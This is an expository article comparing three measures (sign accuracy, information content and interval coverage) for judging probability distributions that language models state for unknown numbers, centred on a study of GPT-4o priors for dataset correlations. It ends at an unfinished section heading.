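# Judging a language model's stated probability distributions by direction, information content and interval coverage

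## How a language model states a probability distribution

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. Some of those questions have numerical answers that often haven't been published or can't be known yet, such as the correlation between two columns of a new dataset, the share of a population with a disease, or next year's shortfall in the supply of silver. A single number is a poor answer to such a question because it doesn't show how far off it may be. Researchers therefore ask models for a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each possible value, and compare it with the true value once it is known.

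### From a best guess to a distribution

Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, wanted to sort through the thousands of correlations that software finds in large data collections and pick out the few that an expert would not expect. Their example of a correlation that surprises nobody is the one between daily temperature and ice cream sales. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two such quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they always rise together).

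Suppose a model guesses 0.7 and the measured value is 0.4. We can't tell from the guess alone whether this is surprising, because the guess doesn't include how large an error was likely. If the model instead states a normal distribution (the bell curve), it gives both a mean, which is the centre of the curve, and a standard deviation, which measures its spread. With a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, from 0.6 to 0.8, and about 95% lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so a value of 0.4 is surprising.

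The range from 0.50 to 0.90 is a 95% credible interval. The 95% is its nominal level, which is the probability claimed for the interval, whether or not the claim is correct. Some researchers write "prediction interval" or "confidence interval" instead. The terms differ in statistical theory, but in work on language models they usually all mean a range and the probability that the true value lies in it.

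The height of the curve at any point is the density. A correlation can take any value on a continuous scale, so the probability of exactly 0.8 is zero, and only a band of values can have a probability above zero. For a narrow band, that probability is roughly the density times the width. The example curve has a density of 2.42 at 0.8, so a band 0.01 wide around 0.8 holds about 2.4% of the probability. At 0.4 the density is only 0.044. A density can be greater than 1, as long as the total area under the curve is 1.

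A prior is a distribution that someone adopts before seeing any data. Gong and Castro Fernandez compare their model's priors with a uniform prior, which has a density of 0.5 everywhere from −1 to 1 and represents having no idea. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked models for priors on 178 statistics from health, labour and finance datasets, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. They rejected point estimates for the reason above. A statistician can also combine a prior with a handful of real observations to get a better estimate than the observations alone would give.

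### Ways of obtaining the distribution

There are five common ways to get a distribution from a model. The table shows what each might return for the ice cream question, with illustrative figures.

| Method | What comes back | What the provider must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.7 and 0.1 | Text answers |
| Ends of an interval | 0.50 and 0.90, at the 95% level | Text answers |
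| Quantiles | 0.54, 0.63, 0.70, 0.77, 0.86 | Text answers |
| Repeated sampling | 0.7, 0.65, 0.8, 0.7, 0.75 and so on | Many calls, with random variation between answers |
| Token probabilities | "0.7" with probability 0.4, "0.65" with probability 0.2 and so on | The probabilities of several candidate tokens at each step |

**Asking in words** works with any model and takes one call. In one of the methods they compared, Gong and Castro Fernandez asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a correlation and a standard deviation, and cut off the resulting bell curve at −1 and 1. Renda and colleagues also let the model choose the shape: normal for symmetric quantities such as wages, beta for proportions such as disease rates, or lognormal for quantities such as company valuations, which are always positive and occasionally huge. This choice introduces new errors. For example, the centre of a lognormal distribution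 is entered on a logarithmic scale, so a model that enters 30 for a typical value of 30 dollars has stated a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Their prompt warns against this mistake. It also tells the model to describe uncertainty about the population average, not the variation between individuals, since "standard deviation" could refer to either.

Stating only the ends of an interval is a simpler task for the model. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from news articles. They argue that people already talk about uncertain quantities in ranges, and that ranges are more practical to elicit than full distributions. However, nobody can work out a density from two end points without assuming a curve, and even the best guess requires a convention. Qin and Andriushchenko use the midpoint.

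Quantiles describe more of a distribution's shape. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, and Renda and colleagues tried a prompt asking for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. These can show lopsided uncertainty. In the prompt's example, an average house price, the 50% quantile is 420,000 dollars, the 5% quantile is 280,000 and the 95% quantile is 680,000, so the distribution extends further above the middle value than below it. They compared this prompt with one asking for the parameters of a distribution and another asking for a mean and standard deviation, and found that the wording did not meaningfully affect the quality of the answers.

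**Repeated sampling.** A model writes in tokens, which are short strings of characters, and normally picks each one at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Asking the same question a hundred times can therefore produce a hundred different numbers, and their spread serves as the distribution. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, drew 100 answers for each series of numbers they asked a model to continue. This takes a lot of computation, because one number usually takes several tokens and each token requires another run through the model. A hundred answers also give only a rough estimate of the ends of a 95% interval, because only two or three of them fall below its lower end. The spread also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Lowering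 the temperature narrows the spread even though the model has gained no new information.

**Reading token probabilities.** This method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens before it picks one. Gong and Castro Fernandez had GPT-4o reply with a single coefficient in a fixed format, and recorded the most probable tokens at each step of the number. They joined these tokens in every combination, threw out anything that was not a number between −1 and 1, and multiplied the token probabilities along each string. They then merged strings with the same value, such as "0.65" and ".65", and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The multiplication is an approximation because the model computed the probabilities for later digits based on the digits it had already written, which may differ from those in the combined string.

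What comes out is a set of isolated spikes. To get a density at every value, Gong and Castro Fernandez replaced each spike with a small bell curve and added the curves up:

$$f(r)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j} p_j\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(r-r_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $r_j$ is a value the model might have written, $p_j$ is its probability, $\sigma$ is the width of each small curve, and $Z$ scales the combined curve so that the area under it between −1 and 1 is 1. The researcher chooses $\sigma$, so part of the final spread does not come from the model.

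Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, avoided most of this work by choosing questions whose answer is a power of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The model replies with only the exponent, a whole number, so the probabilities of the first token are enough to give the distribution. The method worked with only one of their three commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other providers did not release the 20 most probable tokens it needed.

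Token probabilities have since become harder to get from the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for token probabilities and temperature from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though some of OpenAI's smaller models can still run without it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. Through that software, Claude returns one answer per request and recent models reject any temperature below 1, so a user can get a distribution only by asking for it in text or by repeating the call. Google announced token probabilities for its Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), but one developer reports on the company's forum, in *Missing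 logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return them.

Older results are also becoming hard to repeat. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the version of GPT-4o that Gong and Castro Fernandez used will shut down on 14 January 2027.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have none of these restrictions, so researchers can read every token probability and the model's internal activations. Piskorz and colleagues trained small networks on the activations of one such model, Llama-2-7B, to predict the quantiles that 100 samples would give. This method needs only one run of the model instead of many.

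Researchers do not always prefer token probabilities, even when they are available. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict human behaviour, found that distributions stated in words scored higher than those taken from token probabilities for every model trained to follow instructions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Huang, Diggans and colleagues had models spread probability over 300 airports in a single reply because they judged both sampling and token probabilities infeasible at that scale.

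### The three measures

Suppose a model states distributions for $N$ unknown numbers, and we later observe their true values. For the $i$th number, $r_i$ is the observed value, $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's best guess, $f_i$ is its stated density, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of its credible interval. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

**Sign accuracy** is the share of cases in which the best guess and the observed value have the same sign:

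$$\text{Sign accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{r}_i\, r_i>0]$$

The direction measure is meant to detect when a model has a relationship backwards, such as predicting that house prices fall as household incomes rise. Gong and Castro Fernandez take the peak of the density as the best guess. The measure ignores size, so a guess of 0.1 counts as correct when the truth is 0.9, and it is not useful for quantities that cannot be negative, such as a prevalence rate.

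**Information content** is the negative natural logarithm of the density at the observed value, averaged over the cases:

$$\text{Information content}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\ln f_i(r_i)$$

The score is in nats, and lower is better. It is meant to penalize distributions that gave little density to the observed value, either because they were narrow and in the wrong place or because they were spread too widely. The uniform prior always scores −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The bell curve for ice cream sales scores −0.88 if the data show 0.8. If the data show 0.4, it scores 3.12, much worse than the uniform prior, even though its sign was right.

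**Coverage** is the share of credible intervals that contain the observed value:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[l_i\le r_i\le u_i]$$

Interval coverage is meant to catch a stated spread that does not match the model's actual errors. If a model gives a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.90 and the true value is 0.4, the interval misses. That single miss doesn't show that the 95% claim is wrong, because about one in twenty such intervals should miss. Coverage is therefore measured over many questions, as the share of intervals that contain the true value. Researchers usually read coverage below the nominal level as overconfidence, meaning that the stated spread is too small for the model's errors, and coverage above it as underconfidence.

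Only coverage tests calibration in the strict sense, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model can predict every direction correctly and still state intervals that nearly always miss the true value. Information content improves when the spread better matches the errors, but it also improves when the best guesses move closer to the truth, so a better score could come from either change.

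The literature uses the word "calibrated" loosely. Gong and Castro Fernandez call their prior "calibrated" because they set $\sigma$ to minimise information content, although they then check it by coverage. Renda and colleagues define calibration by frequencies, but their main score for it is the continuous ranked probability score, $\int (F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y])^2\,dx$, where $F(x)$ is the probability stated for values up to $x$ and $y$ is the truth. That score also rewards accurate guesses. A stricter check in their appendix divides each distribution into four parts of equal probability and counts how often the truth falls in each, which should be a quarter of the time.

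A model's 95% intervals may contain the true value 95% of the time even if its 50% intervals don't contain it half the time, which is why Epstein and colleagues tested four levels from 90% to 99.8%. Coverage also doesn't measure sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value.

### Confidence in a single answer

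Much of the research on uncertainty in language models concerns a simpler task, in which the model gives one probability that an answer is right. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models for an answer and a confidence on questions of arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects. They tested for calibration, which means, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and for whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) still scores models on both, and one of its prompts tells the model to divide its probability among several candidate answers and assign the remainder to "None of the above".

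These methods do not carry over easily to an unknown number. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a conventional method that multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a correlation, this method would score "0.69", "0.7" and "0.71" separately, so each could look doubtful even when the model gives nearly all its probability to values around 0.7. A numerical answer can also be close without being exact, as 0.69 is when the true correlation is 0.71.

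Whether the value falls inside an interval is again a yes or no question. But the person asking sets the probability, say 95%, and the model has to find a range wide enough to contain the value with that probability, whereas for an ordinary question the model gives an answer and then chooses a probability for it.

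## The case for using three measures together

Gong and Castro Fernandez compared four priors on sign accuracy, information content and coverage, and found that the best prior depended on the measure. This is the main argument for using all three. They released the study in June 2025, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS later accepted it. The abstract on the conference's site gives the same headline figures.

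### What each measure was for

The priors were meant to stand in for an expert's expectations when an analyst has thousands of correlations to sort. If the prior gave a high density to the correlation that the software measured, the finding is unsurprising and the analyst can skip it. Findings with a low density get higher priority.

The ranking therefore depends on information content. The term comes from information theory, where an event that is certain to happen carries no information and a rare one carries a lot. The average over a large set of everyday correlations measures how improbable ordinary facts are under the model's prior. A prior with a high average is not much use for ranking, because it makes nearly everything look like a discovery.

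That can happen in two ways. A model can predict the wrong direction for a relationship, so that the ordinary direction looks surprising, which sign accuracy detects. It can also predict the right direction but state too small a spread, so that an ordinary error looks like a remarkable finding, which coverage detects. Gong and Castro Fernandez say they wanted a balance between accuracy and calibration. They measure accuracy by the sign and by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the best guess and the observed value, and they measure calibration by coverage. Information content depends on both accuracy and calibration.

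Earlier work on similar distributions relied on fewer measures. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) had language models continue curves from a few known points, and scored them mainly on mean absolute error and information content, which it calls negative log-likelihood (lower is better for both). It compared one model, Mixtral-8×7B, with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves and estimating the uncertainty of the fit. On one of the 12 test functions, the mean absolute errors were almost the same, 12.45 for the language model and 12.79 for the Gaussian process, but the information content was 3.30 and 12.64. On another, the language model had larger errors (0.51 against 0.37) but better information content (−0.80 against 0.03). The size of the errors therefore doesn't determine how much density a distribution gives to the truth. The paper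 presents this comparison as showing well-calibrated uncertainty, but neither score tests calibration separately from accuracy.

### The benchmark

Most of the benchmark comes from a collection that Trummer (2021) assembled for a different purpose. Database software runs faster when it has information about which columns are correlated. *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?* tested whether a neural network could predict this from the column names, without reading the data. Trummer downloaded 3,952 datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing website, and took at most 100 pairs of columns from each so that a few wide tables would not dominate. That gave 119,384 pairs, about half of them numerical.

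Some correlations are easy to predict, such as the 0.99 between points and wins in a football league table. No expert could predict others, such as the 0.10 between a column of bicycle counts named "Williamsburg Bridge" and one named "Unnamed: 0". Gong and Castro Fernandez wrote a prompt that asks a model whether a column's name clearly conveys its meaning. Their main prompts give GPT-4o the column names, the table's name, and descriptions of the dataset and both columns, but GPT-4o never receives the data.

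The benchmark's 2,096 pairs include 2,000 sampled evenly across the range from −1 to 1. The other 96 come from Cause-Effect Pairs, a collection that other researchers built to test methods for telling causes from effects.

Because the true correlations were sampled evenly, one near −0.9 is as common as one near 0.1, and an analyst whose tables have a different mix should expect different average scores. Even sampling also makes the uniform prior a stronger baseline than it looks, because no single distribution applied to every pair can do better than its 0.69 nats. A prior that scores well below 0.69 must reflect some knowledge of the particular pair.

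### Four priors

The uniform prior ignores the question. The other three all come from GPT-4o.

For the Gaussian prior, GPT-4o stated a coefficient and a standard deviation in words. The idea follows Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, who asked models for means and standard deviations to use as priors in medical prediction, for example to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia. However, Capstick and colleagues asked each question in 100 different wordings and mixed the 100 bell curves that came back. This matters for the spread. If the $k$th answer has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and all answers have equal weight, the variance of the mixture is

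$$\sigma_{\text{mix}}^2=\text{average of }\sigma_k^2+\text{variance of }\mu_k$$

If every answer has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the means vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.15, the mixture of answers has a standard deviation of 0.18. The Gaussian prior in the correlation study uses only one prompt, so it doesn't account for this variation between wordings, and the study's results should not be read as a test of AutoElicit.

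The last two priors both start from GPT-4o's token probabilities. The example below uses illustrative figures for daily temperature and ice cream sales to show, step by step, how these probabilities become a density.

1. GPT-4o replies with one coefficient, say 0.65.
2. The program records the likely tokens. Suppose the first is "0" with probability 0.98 or a minus sign with probability 0.02, the second is a decimal point (0.96) or another "0" (0.04), and the third is "65" (0.5), "7" (0.3) or "45" (0.2).
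3. Joining the tokens in every combination gives 12 strings. The string "0.65" gets 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.5, or about 0.47.
4. Six of the 12 fall outside the range from −1 to 1, including "0065", which equals 65, and the program discards them.
5. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.96. After rescaling, the value 0.65 has probability 0.49, 0.7 has 0.29 and 0.45 has 0.20, while −0.65, −0.7 and −0.45 share the last 0.02.
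6. Small bell curves of width $\sigma$ smooth these six values into a density.

The multiplication is least reliable for the negative values in step 5. After a minus sign, the algorithm reuses the probabilities of digits that follow "0.", although GPT-4o might have continued a negative number quite differently.

Requeima and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the probability of each token given the ones actually before it. For a value between 0.65 and 0.66, and a model that writes one digit at a time, their method gives

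$$p(0)\times p(.\mid 0)\times p(6\mid 0.)\times p(5\mid 0.6)$$

and dividing by the width of the band, 0.01, turns the probability into a density. They also put a marker after every number in the prompt so that the probability of 12 doesn't include the probability of 120. This is more exact, but it requires a model that will score any string the researcher chooses, and they used six open-weight models. Gong and Castro Fernandez needed a single call to a commercial model for each pair.

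The two token-probability priors differ only in the width $\sigma$ in step 6. One uses a standard statistical rule that sets the width from the spread of the values, which gave a median width of 0.08. The other uses a width of 0.4, five times as large, for every pair. Gong and Castro Fernandez chose 0.4 because it gave the lowest average information content on 300 held-out pairs. They call the result the Logit-based Calibrated Prior, shortened here to the tuned prior.

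In the ice cream example, a width of 0.08 gives a density of 3.7 at 0.65 and 0.007 at 0.2. A width of 0.4 gives 1.2 and 0.68 at the same two points. The narrow version scores 1.2 nats better if the true correlation is 0.65 and 4.5 nats worse if it is 0.2. It therefore scores better on average only if the truth is near 0.65 at least about four times as often as it is near 0.2.

### Results

The peak of the tuned prior had the right sign for 78.8% of the pairs, and its mean absolute error was 0.26. The sign was nearly always right for strong correlations but much less often for weak ones. The table gives the other two measures for all four priors. The third column converts the average information content back into a density by taking $e^{-x}$.

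| Prior | Information content (nats) | Equivalent density | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, tuned width of 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 89.2% |
| Uniform | 0.69 | 0.50 | 92.3% |
| Token probabilities, standard rule | 1.73 | 0.18 | 59.9% |
| Gaussian, stated in words | 4.10 | 0.017 | 49.1% |

Differences in nats are easier to understand as ratios. If one prior has an information content of $a$ and another of $b$, the second gave the observed values $e^{a-b}$ times as much density, on a geometric average. The gap between the Gaussian and uniform priors is 3.41 nats, a factor of about 30, so an analyst who asked GPT-4o for a bell curve and took it literally gave the observed values about one-thirtieth of the density that someone with no opinion would have given them. The tuned prior beat the uniform one by 0.42 nats, a factor of about 1.5, which is a real but modest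 gain.

A geometric average gives a lot of weight to bad misses. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a guess that is off by 0.2 scores 2 nats worse than a perfect guess, and one that is off by 0.6 scores 18 nats worse. A minority of very confident mistakes could therefore account for much of a score of 4.10, so that score doesn't show that the typical Gaussian prior was very poor.

The two token-probability priors give the cleanest comparison because they use the same replies from GPT-4o, the same candidate values and the same probabilities. Both have a sign accuracy of 78.8%, so anyone who checked only direction would rate them equally good. But changing the width raised coverage from 59.9% to 89.2% and lowered information content by 1.46 nats, so the observed values received about 4.3 times as much density.

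All of this improvement came from the 300 correlations that Gong and Castro Fernandez measured to choose the width, not from GPT-4o knowing more about the columns. The standard rule is sound for its intended purpose, which is to recover the distribution that a set of values came from. Here, that is the distribution of GPT-4o's possible answers. Finding out how far those answers tend to fall from the truth requires measured data.

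The comparison between the tuned and Gaussian priors is less clean, because two things changed at once. One prior uses token probabilities and the other uses words, but the tuned prior also had the benefit of 300 known answers, and nobody adjusted the Gaussian prior in the same way. A rough calculation suggests that the adjustment matters more. For a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, an error of $e$ has an information content of

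$$\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

GPT-4o stated a standard deviation of 0.1 for about three-quarters of the pairs. If it had done so for all of them, an average score of 4.10 nats would correspond to a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 0.33. Bell curves with the same centres and a standard deviation of 0.33 would then have scored about 0.31, almost as good as the tuned prior's 0.27. This estimate is rough because it ignores the cut-off at −1 and 1 and the pairs with other stated widths. Still, much of the Gaussian prior's bad score probably comes from its curves being too narrow, and reading the token probabilities may have added little.

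Gong and Castro Fernandez do offer a separate argument for token probabilities, which is that GPT-4o's beliefs are not shaped like a bell curve. They fitted a normal distribution to the token probabilities for each pair and applied a chi-square test, a standard check of whether observed counts match expected ones. The test rejected the normal shape for 2,095 of the 2,096 pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Token probabilities are not counts, so they treated each set as if it were 1,000 observations. With $M$ observations, where $p_j$ is the model's probability for a value and $q_j$ is the fitted one, the test statistic is

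$$\chi^2=M\sum_j\frac{(p_j-q_j)^2}{q_j}$$

The test statistic grows in proportion to $M$, so with a large enough $M$ the test will reject any shape that isn't an exact match for a bell curve. A handful of separate values such as 0.65 and 0.7 will rarely match a smooth curve exactly. The test doesn't measure whether the departure from a bell curve is large enough to matter for a user.

### Why no single measure was enough

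If coverage were the only measure, the uniform prior would rank first. Its 95% interval runs from −0.95 to 0.95 for every pair, so its coverage of 92.3% is the share of the benchmark's correlations that fall in that range. Shuffling all the column names would not change it. The interval is also useless to an analyst because it excludes only nearly perfect correlations.

Information content ranks the tuned prior first and the uniform prior second. It ranks the standard-rule prior well behind the uniform one, at 1.73 against 0.69, even though the standard-rule prior had the right sign in almost four out of five cases and the uniform prior has no peak from which to take a sign. Someone who only wants to know whether two quantities rise together would be wrong to discard the standard-rule prior's answers because of that score. The score also doesn't show what needs fixing. We know the standard-rule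 prior's problem was its width because its sign accuracy was fine and its coverage was not.

Coverage also shows a fault in the winning prior that information content doesn't show. The tuned prior's 95% intervals missed 10.8% of the observed values, more than twice the expected 5%. With 2,096 pairs, chance would usually move the figure by only about half a percentage point, or somewhat more if pairs from the same dataset tend to miss together. So the prior that Gong and Castro Fernandez call calibrated is still overconfident at this level. They chose its width for the best average density, which doesn't guarantee that the 95% intervals contain 95% of the values.

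Another of their results supports using the peak of the distribution, but not its spread. Following Trummer, they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, on 20% of the benchmark to predict whether two columns are correlated more strongly than some threshold. They had to repeat the training for each threshold. The tuned prior needed no retraining and did better at every threshold they tried, with an accuracy of up to 84%. They got its yes or no answers by comparing only the peak with the threshold, so a bare best guess from GPT-4o should do about as well.

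The spread matters when ranking findings by surprise. In a trial on public data from Chicago, the tuned prior moved most of the expert-flagged correlations towards the top of the list.

### Invented worlds

All of these results are open to the objection that GPT-4o may have been trained on many of Kaggle's public datasets, or on articles about them. A sign accuracy of 78.8% would be less impressive if GPT-4o had memorised the answers, because analysts mostly care about data that nobody has analysed yet.

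To test this, Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 pairs from Cause-Effect Pairs for which GPT-4o had already predicted the right sign, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to invent a situation, in two or three sentences, that would reverse each relationship. In the example they gave Gemini, income rises with education on Earth, but in another world education makes people less capable. They told Gemini not to mention the correlation, and read all 84 descriptions to check that the reversal made sense and that no sentence revealed the answer. GPT-4o then predicted the correlation in the invented world. They used the real correlation with its sign flipped as the "observed" value.

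A model that only reproduced memorized correlations would have got all 84 signs wrong. GPT-4o got 80 right, or 95.2%. Its mean absolute error was 0.30, its information content was 0.25 and its 95% intervals contained 92.9% of the flipped values.

The sign result is the one that counts, because the error, the information content and the coverage all assume that a correlation of 0.6 becomes exactly −0.6 when education starts to make people less capable. Nobody collected data in these worlds, and there is no reason the correlation should reverse so exactly. The 92.3% coverage given for the uniform prior is also doubtful. It can't be a share of 84 pairs, because 77 hits would be 91.7% and 78 would be 92.9%. It equals the uniform prior's coverage on the full benchmark, so it may have been carried over from there.

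Gong and Castro Fernandez attribute two of the four errors to faulty reasoning. In one, cars have unstable experimental engines, and more horsepower makes an explosion more likely, so drivers of powerful cars accelerate gently. Horsepower should then correlate positively with the time to reach 100 km/h. GPT-4o correctly explained that these drivers would take longer, but gave a negative correlation. They think it failed at the last step, from slower acceleration to a longer time. But the prompt asked for the coefficient before the explanation, so GPT-4o had already given the sign when it wrote the explanation, which may not describe how it reached the number.

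The test shows that GPT-4o can adjust its prediction to a situation it is told about, but not how it arrived at its answers for the real pairs, where remembering and reasoning would usually lead to the same sign. Testing GPT-4o on correlations from data collected after its training ended would distinguish remembering from reasoning more directly.

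## The case for judging by direction

Many decisions depend on whether an effect is positive or negative. A ministry reviewing a job-training scheme first wants to know whether the scheme raises or lowers earnings, and the exact amount may not change the ministry's decision. Sign accuracy measures the part of a model's answer that users like this will act on.

### Why the sign can matter most

Statisticians made this argument about experiments long before anyone asked language models to predict their results. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, point out that the usual significance test guards against announcing an effect when the true effect is exactly zero. They doubt that true effects are ever exactly zero, and worry more that a researcher might call a treatment helpful when it is harmful, which is a Type S (sign) error.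 For comparisons of teaching programmes that may all do very little, they also recommend considering Type M (magnitude) errors, such as calling an effect large when it is close to zero.

*A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) argues that investors need to anticipate whether returns will be positive or negative more than they need statistically accurate forecasts. It tests its forecasts with a trading rule that uses only their direction. The argument is weaker when moves are small, because each switch in the test costs 0.1% of the portfolio. An investor who buys in after correctly predicting a 0.05% rise would lose money.

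Sign accuracy also has practical advantages. It needs only a best guess, so it works with models that don't release token probabilities, and it doesn't require assuming a bell curve or choosing a smoothing width. A 78.8% rate of getting the direction right is easier to understand than a score of 0.27 nats. Sign accuracy also allows comparisons between effects in different units, such as pounds of income and years of schooling.

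The measure is also unaffected if all of a model's guesses are too large or too small by the same factor. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, includes a formula for the case where forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves centred on zero. If $c$ is the correlation between them,

$$\text{Sign accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a sign accuracy of 67%, and 0.9 gives 86%. Doubling every forecast changes neither the correlation nor the sign accuracy. This is useful because models can rank effects well and still get their size wrong. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, GPT-4's predictions for 469 effects from 70 US survey experiments correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overestimated them. Someone who only wants to know which way each effect goes could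 use such predictions without correcting their size.

### The mix of weak and strong effects

The direction of a strong effect is easier to predict than that of a weak one. In the correlation study, Gong and Castro Fernandez found that sign accuracy was lowest for observed correlations near −0.15, rose sharply once the correlation was stronger than about 0.3 in either direction, and was nearly perfect from 0.7 upward. The overall sign accuracy of 78.8% therefore depends on how many correlations of each strength the benchmark contains.

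The table shows how much this could matter. The accuracies in the second column are illustrative, chosen to match the pattern they describe.

| Strength of correlation | Sign accuracy | Share of an even sample | Share of a mostly weak sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 55% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Above 0.7 | 99% | 30% | 5% |
| **Overall sign accuracy** | | **78%** | **63%** |

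The same model's score drops from 78% to 63% even though its ability is unchanged. Gong and Castro Fernandez sampled correlations evenly because their Kaggle collection had too many extreme ones, so GPT-4o would probably have scored higher on the original collection. They also kept only statistically significant correlations, which removed some of the hardest cases.

When an effect is very weak, its observed sign may be wrong. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the example of a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, against 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.3 percentage points, and earlier research suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. They calculated that a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong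 sign 46% of the time if the true difference were 0.1 points, about 40% of the time if it were 0.3 points, and 19% of the time if it were 1 point. The risk almost disappears in a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) puts the threshold for a negligible risk much lower, at a chance of about 30%. A model that correctly predicts the direction of a tiny effect can therefore lose marks because the experiment's observed sign was wrong.

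*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size instead of worrying about the sign of effects near zero. Similarly, an analyst who considers correlations weaker than 0.1 unimportant could score whether a model correctly places each correlation above 0.1, below −0.1 or in between. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, calls Type S and Type M errors "not perfect" but a step forward, and says he wouldn't typically use the tools in that paper himself because they still rely on statistical significance.

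Judging direction is much harder when the options include effects that are not clearly positive or negative. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers and asked 19 models whether each study had reported a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect or a mixed result. The best models were right about 84% of the time. But across all models and tests, accuracy was 78% for positive effects, 64% for negative effects, 35% for mixed results and only 19% for no significant effect. Most findings in the collection have a clear direction, so the overall score mostly reflects accuracy on positive and negative effects.

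### Always predicting improvement

Sign accuracy also depends on how many observed values are positive. If 60% are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 60%. The correlation benchmark largely avoids this imbalance because its evenly sampled part has 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive correlations. Always answering "positive" would score between 48% and 52%, so GPT-4o's 78.8% reflects knowledge of the pairs.

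That is not true of every score that looks high. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI agent's explanation of a planned experiment helps to predict the result. Each experiment changed how a small machine-learning model was built, for example by giving it new input features or training it for longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted how much the change would affect performance, giving a best guess and an 80% interval. It made separate forecasts from a description of the experiment alone, from the description plus the agent's explanation, and from the description plus an explanation written for a different experiment. The researchers recorded the forecasts for all 336 experiments before looking at the outcomes.

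In 120 of the experiments, the agent chose the change as well as explaining it. It stated a direction 111 times, and 109 of those were "improvement". It was right 65 times, or 58.6%. If it had said "improvement" every time, it would have been right 64 times, or 57.7%. Its other two predictions, one of a decline and one of no change, gained it one correct answer.

An agent that picks a change presumably expects it to help, so these predictions are less odd than they look. But the researchers assigned the changes in another 144 experiments, on datasets from the public collection OpenML, and the results were similar. Forecasts from the description alone had the right sign 63.19% of the time, against 62.5% for always predicting improvement, a difference of one experiment. Tiny changes in performance don't explain the failure, because both methods scored 68.6% on the 86 experiments where performance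 moved by at least 0.01.

The forecasts still contained some information. In the first 120 experiments, the point forecasts had a correlation of 0.50 with the actual changes. They gave some indication of which changes would help more, even though the stated directions were almost always the same. Sign accuracy can therefore make a model look skilful when it is repeating the most common answer, and it can also miss information about the size of the changes.

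Copying the result of a related study is another simple rule that is hard to beat. In a second test, Lee and colleagues gave each model a related study's result and asked it to predict the result of a new study. Copying the related result was right 70.12% of the time. The 19 models averaged 74.75%, and GPT-4o scored only 64.6%. In the 124 of 415 cases where the two studies disagreed, the models averaged 44%, compared with 56% when they had not seen the related result. A fair report of sign accuracy should therefore include the score of the best simple rule.

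### Explanations that widen intervals

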